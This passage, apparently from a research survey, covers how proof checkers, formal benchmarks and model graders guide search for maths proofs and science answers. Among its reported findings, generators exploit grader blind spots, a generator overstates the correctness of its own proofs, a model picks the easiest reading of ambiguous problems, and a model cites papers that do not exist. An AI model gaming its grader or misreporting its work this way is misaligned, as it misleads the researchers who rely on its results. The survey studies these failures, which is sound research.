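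Lean's developers also test kernels against one another on shared examples. Breitner (2026) reported in February that their test site, Lean Kernel Arena, included five checkers, three of them complete. The site now has a test for the bug behind the Collatz proof (*Test "nested-unused-param"*), and current versions of nanoda and the official kernel both reject the example. Such tests prevent old bugs from returning but can't rule out new ones.

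If a search stops when a proof compiles and runs the stricter checks only afterwards, a false proof can end it before it finds a genuine one. Running the stricter checks on every proof that compiles lets the search continue after a rejection. Lean Eval, a benchmark from Lean, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution, which at least keeps false successes out of its scores.

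### When the formal statement is wrong

None of these checks can detect misformalisation, where the formal statement doesn't mean the same thing as the original problem. A misformalised statement may be impossible to prove, easier than intended or about something else, so the result can be misleading even when the kernel is correct.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The original problem concerns an endless repeating word made of the letters a and b. Its smallest period, the shortest distance after which it repeats, is N, and N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive whole number n. The task is to prove a statement about the short words that appear in the pattern.

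The formal statement expressed "N is the smallest period" as an assumption that no smaller natural number is a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word. Since N is greater than 0, this assumption was always false.

A statement with contradictory assumptions is called vacuous, because every conclusion follows from them. The paper includes a model-generated proof that derives the contradiction without addressing the short words. Lean correctly accepts this proof. Changing the statement to rule out only smaller positive periods removes the error, and CombiBench's developers have since corrected the error.

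Other mistakes make a true problem unprovable. A problem in the FormalMath benchmark asks how two sets are related:

- M contains the numbers a² + 1, where a is a positive whole number.
- N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where b is a positive whole number.

Every number in M is also in N, because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1. But the formal version uses natural numbers, and Lean's subtraction on these replaces any negative result with zero. When b is 1, 2 or 3, b² − 4b becomes 0, so the whole expression gives 5 instead of 2, 1 or 2 respectively. The number 2 is still in M but no longer in N, so the formal claim is false. Even with a perfect critic, no amount of search would find a proof.

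If the original problem is wrong, a faithful translation of it will be wrong too. One problem in ProverBench, a benchmark released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, asks for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It defines u as y − 2x and gives the solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. This swaps x and u. Substituting y = u + 2x into the equation gives u² − 3x² = 1, so the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The formal version adds another error by leaving out the definition of u.

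To find such faults, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. Some checks tried to disprove a statement with small numbers or to derive a contradiction from its assumptions. Others flagged risky operations, such as division where the program couldn't prove the denominator was nonzero.

The checks produced 4,833 findings, but most were warnings that might not point to a real fault. The team had mechanical proof of a problem in 398 cases. The findings included 199 axioms declared in ProverBench, which probably make up about half of the 398. An axiom in a benchmark can let a prover assume what it should have to prove. Another 79 findings were counterexamples.

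These totals don't give an error rate, because the 13 versions overlap and one statement can trigger several checks. The seven versions of miniF2F had between 0 and 13 proven faults each, so it is important to know which version a prover was tested on, but papers often omit this. The audit didn't cover PutnamBench.

Correcting a benchmark can raise or lower scores. One team chose 20 statements with mechanically proven faults and repaired them by hand. The original versions were unprovable, and neither DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nor Kimina-Prover-8B solved any of them. After the repairs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

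Provers scored lower on a corrected version of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, than on the original. Some of the original statements had been easier than the problems they were meant to represent. A benchmark can contain errors that make some statements easier and others harder, so an overall score may look reasonable even if many of the statements are wrong.

Wider search doesn't help when a formal statement is unprovable, but when the statement is too weak, it is more likely to find an unintended proof. A higher pass rate on such a problem would then reflect a fault in the statement.

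### Reviewing the statement

Automatic checks are good at finding contradictions and risky arithmetic, but they can't check whether a formal statement matches the problem's intended meaning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore tested language models as reviewers on 92 problems with known labels. Each model received a problem and its formal version, and marked each of six kinds of error as present or absent.

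The models found most of the errors but raised many false alarms. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87%, and 30% of its warnings were correct. Both were better at detecting missing conditions than changes to the problem's logic in the formal version. Newer models may do better, but these results support using a model to select statements for human review, but not to approve statements.

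A prover can also help test a statement before anyone uses it in a benchmark. Rute recommended that DeepSeek use its own models to search ProverBench for false statements and contradictory assumptions. A proof of either reveals a fault that a human reader may have missed, but failing to find one doesn't show that the statement is right.

Sometimes people notice an error in a formal statement only when a prover proves it too easily. Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, appeared to solve problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's large collection. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

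An unexpectedly short proof is a good reason to reread the formal statement, but even a long proof can leave out part of the original problem. A 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and then asks when equality holds. Some versions of miniF2F contain only the first part. The inequality is true and takes real work to prove, so looking for contradictions or suspiciously easy proofs would not reveal the omission, and someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

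## Proofs written in ordinary language and graded by models

Searching for proofs in ordinary language avoids misformalisation, because nobody has to translate the problem into Lean, but it also means Lean's kernel can't check the proofs. A language model grades them instead, and the search uses the grades to choose which proofs to revise and when to stop. Answer keys help little, because many of these problems have no final answer and a proof can reach the right answer through faulty steps.

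### How a model grades a proof

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) includes the full instructions for a model that graded solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model checks each solution step by step, without repairing anything, and sorts each fault into one of two classes.

A critical error is a false statement or an invalid deduction. One example in the instructions is the claim that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. With 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, this would imply 2 > 3. The grader skips later steps that rely on the error but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as a separate case. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument. The grader records the gap, assumes the step is true and continues.

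Gaps are harder to judge than errors, because a proof with a small gap can look merely concise. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of model graders on university-level proofs, uses two marking standards for this reason. One follows an undergraduate course, and the other lets a proof omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. Two graders using different standards can therefore disagree about a proof even if both have read it correctly.

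### Training a grader, and a generator to satisfy it

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to mark each proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs and had mathematicians mark a sample. During training, the grader's reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the mathematicians' mark.

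Under that reward, a grader could earn full credit for giving a flawed proof the right mark even if it reported a fault that did not exist. Such reports would mislead a search that uses them to revise proofs. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the mark, and multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's marks stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these ratings as well as the ones used in the reward, so part of the rise could come from reports that exploit its mistakes.

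The generator had a different weakness. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found faults. The team changed its reward to

0.76 × grader's mark + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The second part is high if the mark the generator gives its own proof is close to the grader's and the meta-verifier approves of the generator's reasons for that mark. The table assumes full approval.

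| Grader's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a fault in a proof earns a higher reward than hiding it. But the reward depends on the grader's mark, so a false proof that the grader marks as correct also receives 1.00, and training can make such proofs more common.

Retraining the grader on the generator's new proofs should reduce this risk. To label those proofs, Shao and colleagues graded each one many times and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. A proof got a low mark if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports, and full marks if it confirmed none. This procedure replaced the human markers in the last two rounds of training, and they say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. Still, a proof whose faults are missed in every grading is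 labelled correct, which trains the next grader to miss them too.

### Up to 8,000 proofs for one problem

For the hardest problems, the final model both wrote and graded the proofs:

1. Write 64 proofs and grade each one 64 times.
2. Take the 64 proofs with the highest average marks and pair each with 8 of its gradings, preferably ones that report faults.
3. Write a revised proof for each pair, 512 in all, and add them to the pool.
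4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 gradings.

A search that ran to the end would produce over 8,000 proofs and about half a million gradings for a single problem.

Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem. On the 2024 Putnam competition, the model solved 11 of 12 problems completely and the other with minor errors. It scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. These results show that a learned grader can guide a very wide search to correct proofs.

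The experts marked only one proof per problem, at the end, so these results don't measure how often the grader passed a false proof or whether it did so more often as the pool grew. Proofs of problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO scored higher after more rounds of revision, but the model's own grader gave those scores, so they wouldn't reflect any faults the grader misses.

### A smaller search with the same idea

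Huang and Yang used existing models without further training. The model writes a solution, improves it and receives the grader's report. Before revising the solution, it can remove mistaken complaints from the report, much as the meta-verifier would. The search accepts a solution only if it passes five gradings.

This procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO with any of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. In earlier tests by MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, the same three models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when each chose the best of its own 32 solutions. The gain comes from both revision and better selection, since revision can produce a proof that none of the 32 samples contained. MathArena also tested the procedure on a 2025 contest for university students, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

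Huang and Yang observed that their grader seldom missed a critical error, and that when it did, running it again would very likely catch the error. They say they did not measure its error rate.

### What experts found in Aletheia's accepted proofs

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a system with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Gemini. They work on a problem until the verifier approves a solution or the budget runs out. Aletheia often returns no solution, so experts could check how many of the solutions it did return were right.

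| Problems | Solutions returned | Correct, according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 olympiad-level problems | 29 | 96% |
| PhD-level exercises | For under 60% of problems | Over 82% |
| FirstProof: 10 research problems, two runs | 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 700 open problems from Erdős's collection | 212 | 63 of the 200 with a clear verdict |

Aletheia was run twice on FirstProof and solved six of the ten problems, counting a problem as solved if experts accepted either run's solution. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems, but experts rejected two solutions from one run and one from the other, so a user with only one run would have received at least one bad proof. The experts also disagreed on one of the nine accepted solutions, which five of seven rated correct.

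On the Erdős problems, experts found fundamental flaws in 137 of the 200 solutions, or 68.5%. The Erdős run used an older and weaker base model, but the difficulty of the problems could explain most of the gap between this result and the olympiad one. Aletheia had a technically correct solution to 63 problems, and another 12 were too ambiguous to mark. It returned flawed solutions to 137 of the remaining 625, or 22%. As with pass-or-fail checkers, the share of returned solutions that are flawed depends on how often the generator succeeds. If a system solved 90% of its problems and returned flawed solutions to 22% of the rest, about 98% of the solutions it returned would be correct.

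Of the 63 correct solutions, 50 answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues note that the model tends to choose the reading of an ambiguous problem that is easiest to answer. A proof written in ordinary language can therefore prove the wrong statement, just as a Lean proof can.

The team tested Gemini Deep Think, the system behind Aletheia, on the olympiad problems with increasing amounts of compute. Scores from human experts rose substantially and then levelled off, with no sign of the fall that strong over-optimisation would cause. The team did not report how the share of false proofs changed with the number of candidates.

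### Error rates, and the errors that graders miss

Direct comparisons with human markers suggest that model graders still make many mistakes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive graders on 1,000 proofs with human marks. When all three had to pass a proof, humans had also passed 85.5% of the accepted proofs, so about one in seven was a false accept. A majority vote accepted 91.2% of the good proofs but produced more false accepts. The graders could consult a correct proof and a marking scheme, which aren't available in a search on an unsolved problem.

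In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to 2025 US olympiad problems, then compared models' marks with human marks on the usual scale from 0 to 7. Their measure of agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and it penalises large differences most. Two human experts reached 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them.

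Papers seem to rarely report separate grader error rates for skipped cases, false lemmas and wrong citations. *GTBench* (2026), a set of graph theory problems, shows why an overall rate can be misleading. On one group of problems, a model judge passed 82% of GPT-5's answers and human experts passed 81%. But on some topics, the judge and the experts disagreed about what was wrong with the models' answers. In one case, experts mostly found hallucinations, while the judge classified the same answers as using the wrong algorithm. The judge may have missed subtle errors in definitions. In a search that revises proofs, a grader that correctly rejects a proof but misidentifies the error can lead the generator to rewrite a sound step.

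Wrong citations are also hard to catch, because every deduction from a false citation can be valid and the grader has to read the cited paper to find the error. Without web access, the model behind Aletheia supported a claim about knots with a paper that doesn't exist. After it was trained to use web search, it made fewer such mistakes, but it still credited a "classical result" on prime factors to a real 1976 paper that doesn't contain it. The *DeepSeekMath-V2* instructions avoid this problem by denying full marks to any solution that cites a result without proving it. That is reasonable for olympiad problems, but research proofs often depend on results that took whole papers to prove.

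### When grading again helps

Repeated grading works well against random mistakes. If a grader misses the fault in a false proof 30% of the time, independently at each reading, the proof passes five readings with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. But if 1% of false proofs contain a fault that the grader never detects, those proofs pass any number of readings. The table shows the effect on a search that writes 500 false proofs and no correct one, and accepts a proof only if it passes every reading.

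| Readings per proof | Chance of a false accept, random mistakes only | Chance with the 1% blind spot added | A correct proof passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 70% | 99.8% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 99.3% | 60% |
| 64 | Almost 0% | 99.3% | 4% |

The last column assumes that each reading wrongly rejects a correct proof 5% of the time. Ten readings eliminate nearly all the random mistakes but almost none of those caused by the blind spot. Increasing the number of readings to 64 mainly causes more correct proofs to be rejected.

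The US olympiad experiment shows the same limit on real marks. Ospanov and colleagues graded each solution 16 times and took the most common mark. With a reference solution and marking scheme, the average error in the marks, in points out of 7, barely changed:

| Grader | One grading | Most common of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.35 | +1.38 |
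| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | +1.81 |

Three of the four models graded too generously, and voting did not correct this. The team used settings that make a model's responses nearly repeatable, so there was also little random error to average out. Changing the task helped more. When the model had to argue for every possible mark and then rate the arguments, the average amount by which Gemini overmarked fell to 0.34 points.

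Adding a second grading model helps if it misses different errors from the first. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, tested this with three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one with further training on example proofs and gradings (SFT), and one with further reinforcement learning (RL). They applied several acceptance rules to 300 proofs, most of them hard to judge. A jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decided which proofs were correct, so the error rates are measured against the judgments of other models, not people.

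| Graders | Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

If the general release's mistakes were independent across readings, it would have to miss the fault 87% of the time for 31.6% of wrong proofs to pass all eight readings. More likely, it consistently misses certain faults. The SFT version accepted eight wrong proofs, of which the RL version rejected six and the general release only two, so the general release would have been much less useful than the RL version as a second check.

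The search can still succeed when the verifier rejects 81.3% of correct proofs, because rejected proofs stay in the pool. The search can revise them, or submit one if it finds nothing better. A false accept, however, ends the search on that problem.

All three versions still gave full marks to two imperfect proofs, 24 times out of 24. One had a trivial flaw. The other relied on a false claim that columns could be rearranged without changing the problem, and a counterexample refuted its answer.

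That second proof is also relevant to whether wider search makes false accepts more common. The team's full search generated 384 proofs per problem in the first round and 192 in each later round. On 30 test problems, the jury gave full marks to all 13 proofs accepted in the first round. The proof with the false symmetry claim was the last of the 25 accepted, in round six. The team also ran searches in which a single version wrote and graded all the proofs. Each accepted proof received at least 60 gradings, all of them perfect. The last proof accepted in the general release's search earned 3 points out of 7, compared with 1 for the RL version and 7 for the SFT version.

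In three of four searches, the last proof accepted was bad. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but so would the effect Stroebl and colleagues found, where easy problems leave the search early. To tell the two apart, experts would need to mark accepted proofs from small and large pools on the same problems.

### The 2026 Olympiad

By July 2026, the best systems could solve every problem at the IMO. A year earlier, as Chen (2026) recalls in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42. The 2026 scores come from several kinds of marking:

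| System | Score out of 42 | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu (RedNote), dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron | 30 | Official IMO graders |
| Claude Fable 5, in the AutoFyn agent program | 42 | Another model, with past medallists reviewing its reports |
| GLM 5.2, in AutoFyn | 32.0 | Same as above |

Huawei also announced a perfect score for its Celia system, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned one. According to the same article, the investor Deedy Das tested four other systems on the problems outside the official process and reported 42 points for each.

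In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), the system received no grades while it was writing a proof, so the search couldn't exploit the final graders' mistakes. *Magenta* (2026), which also uses Lean, had a model and a former medallist mark its Olympiad solutions independently, which can show where the two disagree.

NVIDIA's entry allows a direct comparison between model marks and official ones. The search's own graders and the separate jury each gave its solutions about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The four solutions that its strict rule had accepted all earned full marks. All of the excess came from Problems 3 and 6, where the rule had accepted nothing and the system submitted its best unfinished attempts. The official graders gave those one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the excess to a blind spot that the two groups of models share. In this case it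 inflated partial credit but did not lead the system to accept an incorrect proof.

The team let the search continue after the deadline. In the eighth round it found a new solution to Problem 6, which its graders scored above the submitted one but did not accept. Human mathematicians, grading unofficially and without the official marking scheme, gave the new solution 4 points out of 7.

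## Science questions, from multiple choice to open research

A reader can check a maths proof from its definitions and earlier steps. Science also depends on facts about the world that a verifier can't establish by logic alone, such as what an enzyme does or how a drug leaves the body. Many science tests still have an answer key, so researchers can measure how search affects accuracy. Open research questions have no key, and the final check may be an experiment.

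### A maths verifier in ten subjects

To support their formula for the largest useful pool, Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects across maths, science, medicine and logic. They used three generators, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to produce the solutions. At a beam width of 4, the search selected from up to 16 candidates per round, for up to 24 rounds.

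The team compared guidance from the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, which was trained only on maths, with guidance from the generator's own confidence. They measured confidence as the probability the generator assigned to the question and the solution so far. This takes no extra computation, because every generator already calculates these probabilities.

| Generator | Guide | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
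|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Confidence | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama | Confidence | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | Confidence | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Mistral | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

When the PRM guided the search, increasing the width from 1 to 4 raised scores by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. When confidence guided it, Qwen's score rose by 0.1 points, while Llama's fell by 5.4 and Mistral's by 3.9. The search makes no selection at width 1, so each generator's two results at that width should differ only by chance, and they differ by at most 0.5 points. The losses for Llama and Mistral are much larger, although results also varied more between subjects and runs at width 4.

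Dalal and colleagues say their formula correctly predicts both patterns. But they inferred the useful width from the results instead of measuring either guide's noise separately, so the experiment illustrates the formula more than it tests it.

A width of 4 is also narrow, but it was the practical limit because one run on one subject took about a week on a single high-end processor. All three generators did best with the PRM at width 4, so the experiment found no turning point for the PRM, and there might be one at any larger width. The experiment also compared search with a single sample instead of a majority vote, which usually does better than one sample. In Liu and colleagues' maths tests, search guided by the same PRM did worse than majority voting.

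Confidence can mislead a search. On high-school biology, Mistral's accuracy fell from 63.0% with a single sample to 59.7% at width 4. In one problem, a path ending in the wrong answer beat a path ending in the right one by 0.009 (−3.0405 to −3.0496). A beam of four would normally keep the runner-up as well, but both paths already contained an answer, so the search was probably choosing which one to return.

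In 44.3% of the 2,770 selections on this subject, the top two candidates scored less than 0.1 apart, and Dalal and colleagues treat choices that close as nearly random. Part of the reason may be that the score averages over the question and every step so far. Competing candidates share much of that text, so even a serious mistake in the latest step may hardly change the score.

The team also examined 25 problems that the single sample got right and the wider search got wrong. The wider search's path consistently scored higher. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that selects for high scores tends to return high-scoring paths whether the answer is right or wrong. The problems where the wider search corrected a mistake would provide a baseline.

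### What the verifier has to know

An average over ten subjects can hide the fact that a verifier helps in maths but not in biology. *VersaPRM* reports each subject separately on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with ten answer options each. The team took up to 150 questions from each of 14 subjects and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write the solutions. With 16 solutions per question, they compared a plain majority vote with one weighted by a PRM's scores.

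The maths PRM in the table was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. VersaPRM started from a similar PRM and was then trained on about 84,000 solutions to other MMLU-Pro questions from all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Plain vote | Vote weighted by maths PRM | Vote weighted by VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.4% | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Physics | 58.5% | 61.5% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
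| Biology | 75.4% | 75.7% | 80.0% |
| Health | 63.4% | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| Law | 35.9% | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| History | 49.2% | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The maths PRM helped in maths, physics and chemistry, but hardly at all in the other subjects. Weighted voting understates this failure, because if a verifier's scores carry no information, the weights roughly cancel out and the result is close to a plain majority vote. Best-of-N with such a verifier is no better than taking a single sample. In the best-of-N tests, the open-source maths PRMs failed to beat majority voting outside maths, while VersaPRM beat it in every group of subjects.

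VersaPRM was also the better guide for beam search and MCTS. Both searches did better than majority voting, and MCTS did best.

Both general knowledge and practice at judging steps seem to matter. A PRM built on a model specialised in maths did worse after the same training, which the team attributes to gaps in that model's general knowledge. Training on a random mix of subjects also worked better than training on the same number of maths examples, even on maths questions.

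A larger Llama model, given the correct answers, had labeled the steps. In a small sample, the team agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. When they removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the model's instructions, agreement on the first group fell to 7%, apparently because the model now faulted nearly every solution. Because they removed both at once, it is unclear which mattered more, but only the definitions would be available for an open research question.

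### Larger pools of answers

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the same questions and training solutions to compare how pool size affects four verifiers under best-of-N. Two, an ORM and a PRM, only gave scores. The other two, also an ORM and a PRM, wrote ten critiques of each solution and averaged the resulting scores.

The table shows accuracy with two Llama generators. With a single sample, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 50.3% of the questions correctly and the 70-billion-parameter model 65.9%.

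| Method | 8B, N = 4 | 8B, N = 8 | 8B, N = 16 | 70B, N = 4 | 70B, N = 8 | 70B, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.5% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| ORM, score only | 61.7% | 64.0% | 64.9% | 72.1% | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| PRM, score only | 61.2% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| ORM with critiques | 63.8% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 73.9% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| PRM with critiques | 58.9% | 62.0% | 64.3% | 71.4% | 72.9% | 73.8% |
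| Coverage | 71.6% | 79.7% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 86.8% | 90.2% |

Every verifier kept improving with more samples from the smaller generator, but with the larger one, the two score-only verifiers stopped improving at eight samples. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage by 3.4 points, but the score-only ORM's accuracy fell by 0.3 points, or about six questions, and its lead over voting almost disappeared. This decline is very small, but the verifiers that wrote critiques continued to gain from the same solutions. All four verifiers had trained on the smaller generator's solutions, so the larger one's mistakes may have been less like those in their training data.

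Coverage exaggerates how much a better verifier could gain here. With ten options per question, sixteen blind guesses would include the right letter 81% of the time, so some of the "correct" solutions probably reached the right letter by luck.

The ORM with critiques was the most accurate verifier, but it took about 100 times as long per solution as the score-only verifiers. Extra computation can't fully explain its accuracy, because the PRM with critiques took about 60 times as long as the score-only verifiers and did worse than they did when the smaller generator was used.

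Lee and colleagues attribute this PRM's weakness partly to long solutions. It stops at the first mistake, so it can't give credit when a later step repairs the error. Longer solutions also give it more steps to misjudge. If the logarithm of each step's score has an independent error with variance σ², multiplying T scores adds those errors, so the logarithm of the product has error variance Tσ². Lee and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. An ORM's error, by contrast, need not grow with length. However, the proof assumes that step scores are multiplied, while the main experiments with the score-only PRM used the lowest step score.

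The measurements support the explanation for only one of the two PRMs. Across the 14 subjects, the PRM with critiques had a smaller advantage over voting where solutions were longer, with a correlation of −0.61. For the score-only PRM, the correlation was near zero, at −0.06.

The training data was another possible cause. The team had discarded critiques that disagreed with the step labels, which removed many of the critiques written for long solutions. But loosening that filter raised the PRM's accuracy by only about half a point at 16 samples.

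A PRM that writes critiques did much better in *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). This model, ThinkPRM, was trained on only 1,000 critiques of maths solutions, covering about 8,000 steps. The paper compares it with a score-only PRM that used the same 14-billion-parameter base model but was trained on about 712,000 step labels from PRM800K.

The test used 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the pool reached 32 solutions, the score-only PRM's accuracy dropped substantially and ThinkPRM led by 8%, or about seven questions. One overrated solution can rarely swing the weighted vote that chose each answer, so the score-only PRM may have overrated several solutions that shared a wrong answer. But with only 86 questions, some of the drop could be due to chance.

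The two studies may disagree because their training data differed. Khalifa and colleagues tested their two PRMs on a subject that neither had trained on, while Lee and colleagues trained theirs on all 14 test subjects. When Lee and colleagues instead trained each verifier on a single subject, the score-only verifiers lost much more accuracy than those that wrote critiques. Critiques therefore seem most useful when relevant training examples are scarce.

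More training in one subject can make a verifier worse in others. Increasing ThinkPRM's training set from 1,000 to 65,000 maths critiques improved its results in maths but lowered them on some tasks outside it. Khalifa and colleagues also warn that the scores of PRMs like ThinkPRM can cluster near 0 and 1, which could leave many solutions in a large pool almost tied at the top.

### Steps that use scientific tools

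A program can look up or calculate some of the facts a verifier doesn't know. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied solutions in which a model searches the literature or runs scientific code, for example to compare protein sequences. Each of these steps can fail because the model chooses the wrong tool, gives it the wrong input or misreads the result.

Running the tools makes a verifier more accurate but slower. On steps about molecules and proteins, a general model was right 51% of the time without tools and 86% with them, but the tool calls took an average of 283 seconds per step. Sci-PRM, which judges a step without running its code, was right 76% of the time and took 0.76 seconds. Checking 1,000 steps in sequence would take more than three days with the tools and about 13 minutes with Sci-PRM. A search could use Sci-PRM on every candidate and run the tools only on the few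 that pass.

Zhao and colleagues report that general models judge tool steps much less well than ordinary ones, but the difference is much smaller when measured against random guessing. They use the F1 score, which is high only if a judge passes most of the good steps and few bad ones. GPT-5 mini scored 0.83 on ordinary steps and 0.53 on tool steps. Random guessing also dropped, from 0.61 to 0.35, presumably because fewer of the tool steps were good. GPT-5 mini's advantage over guessing therefore fell only from 0.22 to 0.18.

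False references were a clearer problem. The table shows how well four models separated real papers from invented ones.

| Verifier | Real papers accepted | Invented papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 68% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 83% |
| Sci-PRM | 54% | 88% |

A search guided by the Llama model would almost never reject an invented reference, while one guided by GPT-5 mini would discard most solutions that cite real work. Even Sci-PRM would accept about 12 of every 100 invented papers, so a large search would still find some that pass.

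Sci-PRM modestly improved the choice of whole solutions. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen generator, it reached 66.0% on questions about laboratory protocols, 44.2% on molecules and proteins, and 66.2% on chemistry, compared with 64.2%, 42.1% and 64.7% for a majority vote among eight solutions. Zhao and colleagues report only one result per test, so the effect of a wider search is unknown.

Their scoring rule could work poorly in a large pool. It adds up the step scores, which was the least accurate method in Cinquin and colleagues' maths comparison. It also subtracts a fixed penalty λ for each step, but an unnecessary step still raises the total if it scores above λ.

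Training the generator with Sci-PRM's scores worked better than selecting with them, at least on molecules and proteins. Accuracy on those tasks reached 54.6%, compared with 40.2% after training with an ORM. Tiwari and colleagues had found that accuracy collapsed when a maths PRM's score was the only reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining Sci-PRM's scores with rewards for correct answers and working tool calls, which would greatly reduce the reward a generator could get from empty solutions.

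### Steps without an answer key

In open research, a step may be a piece of evidence, a hypothesis, an inference or a plan. Suppose a scientist asks a model why a strain of bacteria survives an antibiotic. The model might produce a chain of reasoning like this invented one:

| Kind of step | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A published study found that the strain makes unusually large amounts of a pump protein | Reading the study, and perhaps repeating it |
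| Hypothesis | The pump removes the antibiotic from the cell | An experiment |
| Inference | If so, blocking the pump should make the antibiotic work again | Logic, if the strain has no other defence |
| Plan | Grow the strain with the antibiotic and a pump blocker, and count the survivors | Expert review, then carrying it out |

A verifier can judge whether the hypothesis is plausible, but the text doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is true. The strain might instead make an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic. If both explanations fit everything known so far, neither a person nor a model can reliably pick the right one by reading more carefully.

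Written marking rules can also mislead a search. Under the *VersaPRM* instructions, a step counts as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. This rule is sensible for exam questions, but in open research it would make a search reject most new hypotheses, including the true ones.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Evidence on open research mostly concerns whole ideas rather than their steps. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and blindly review ideas from both experts and a language model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

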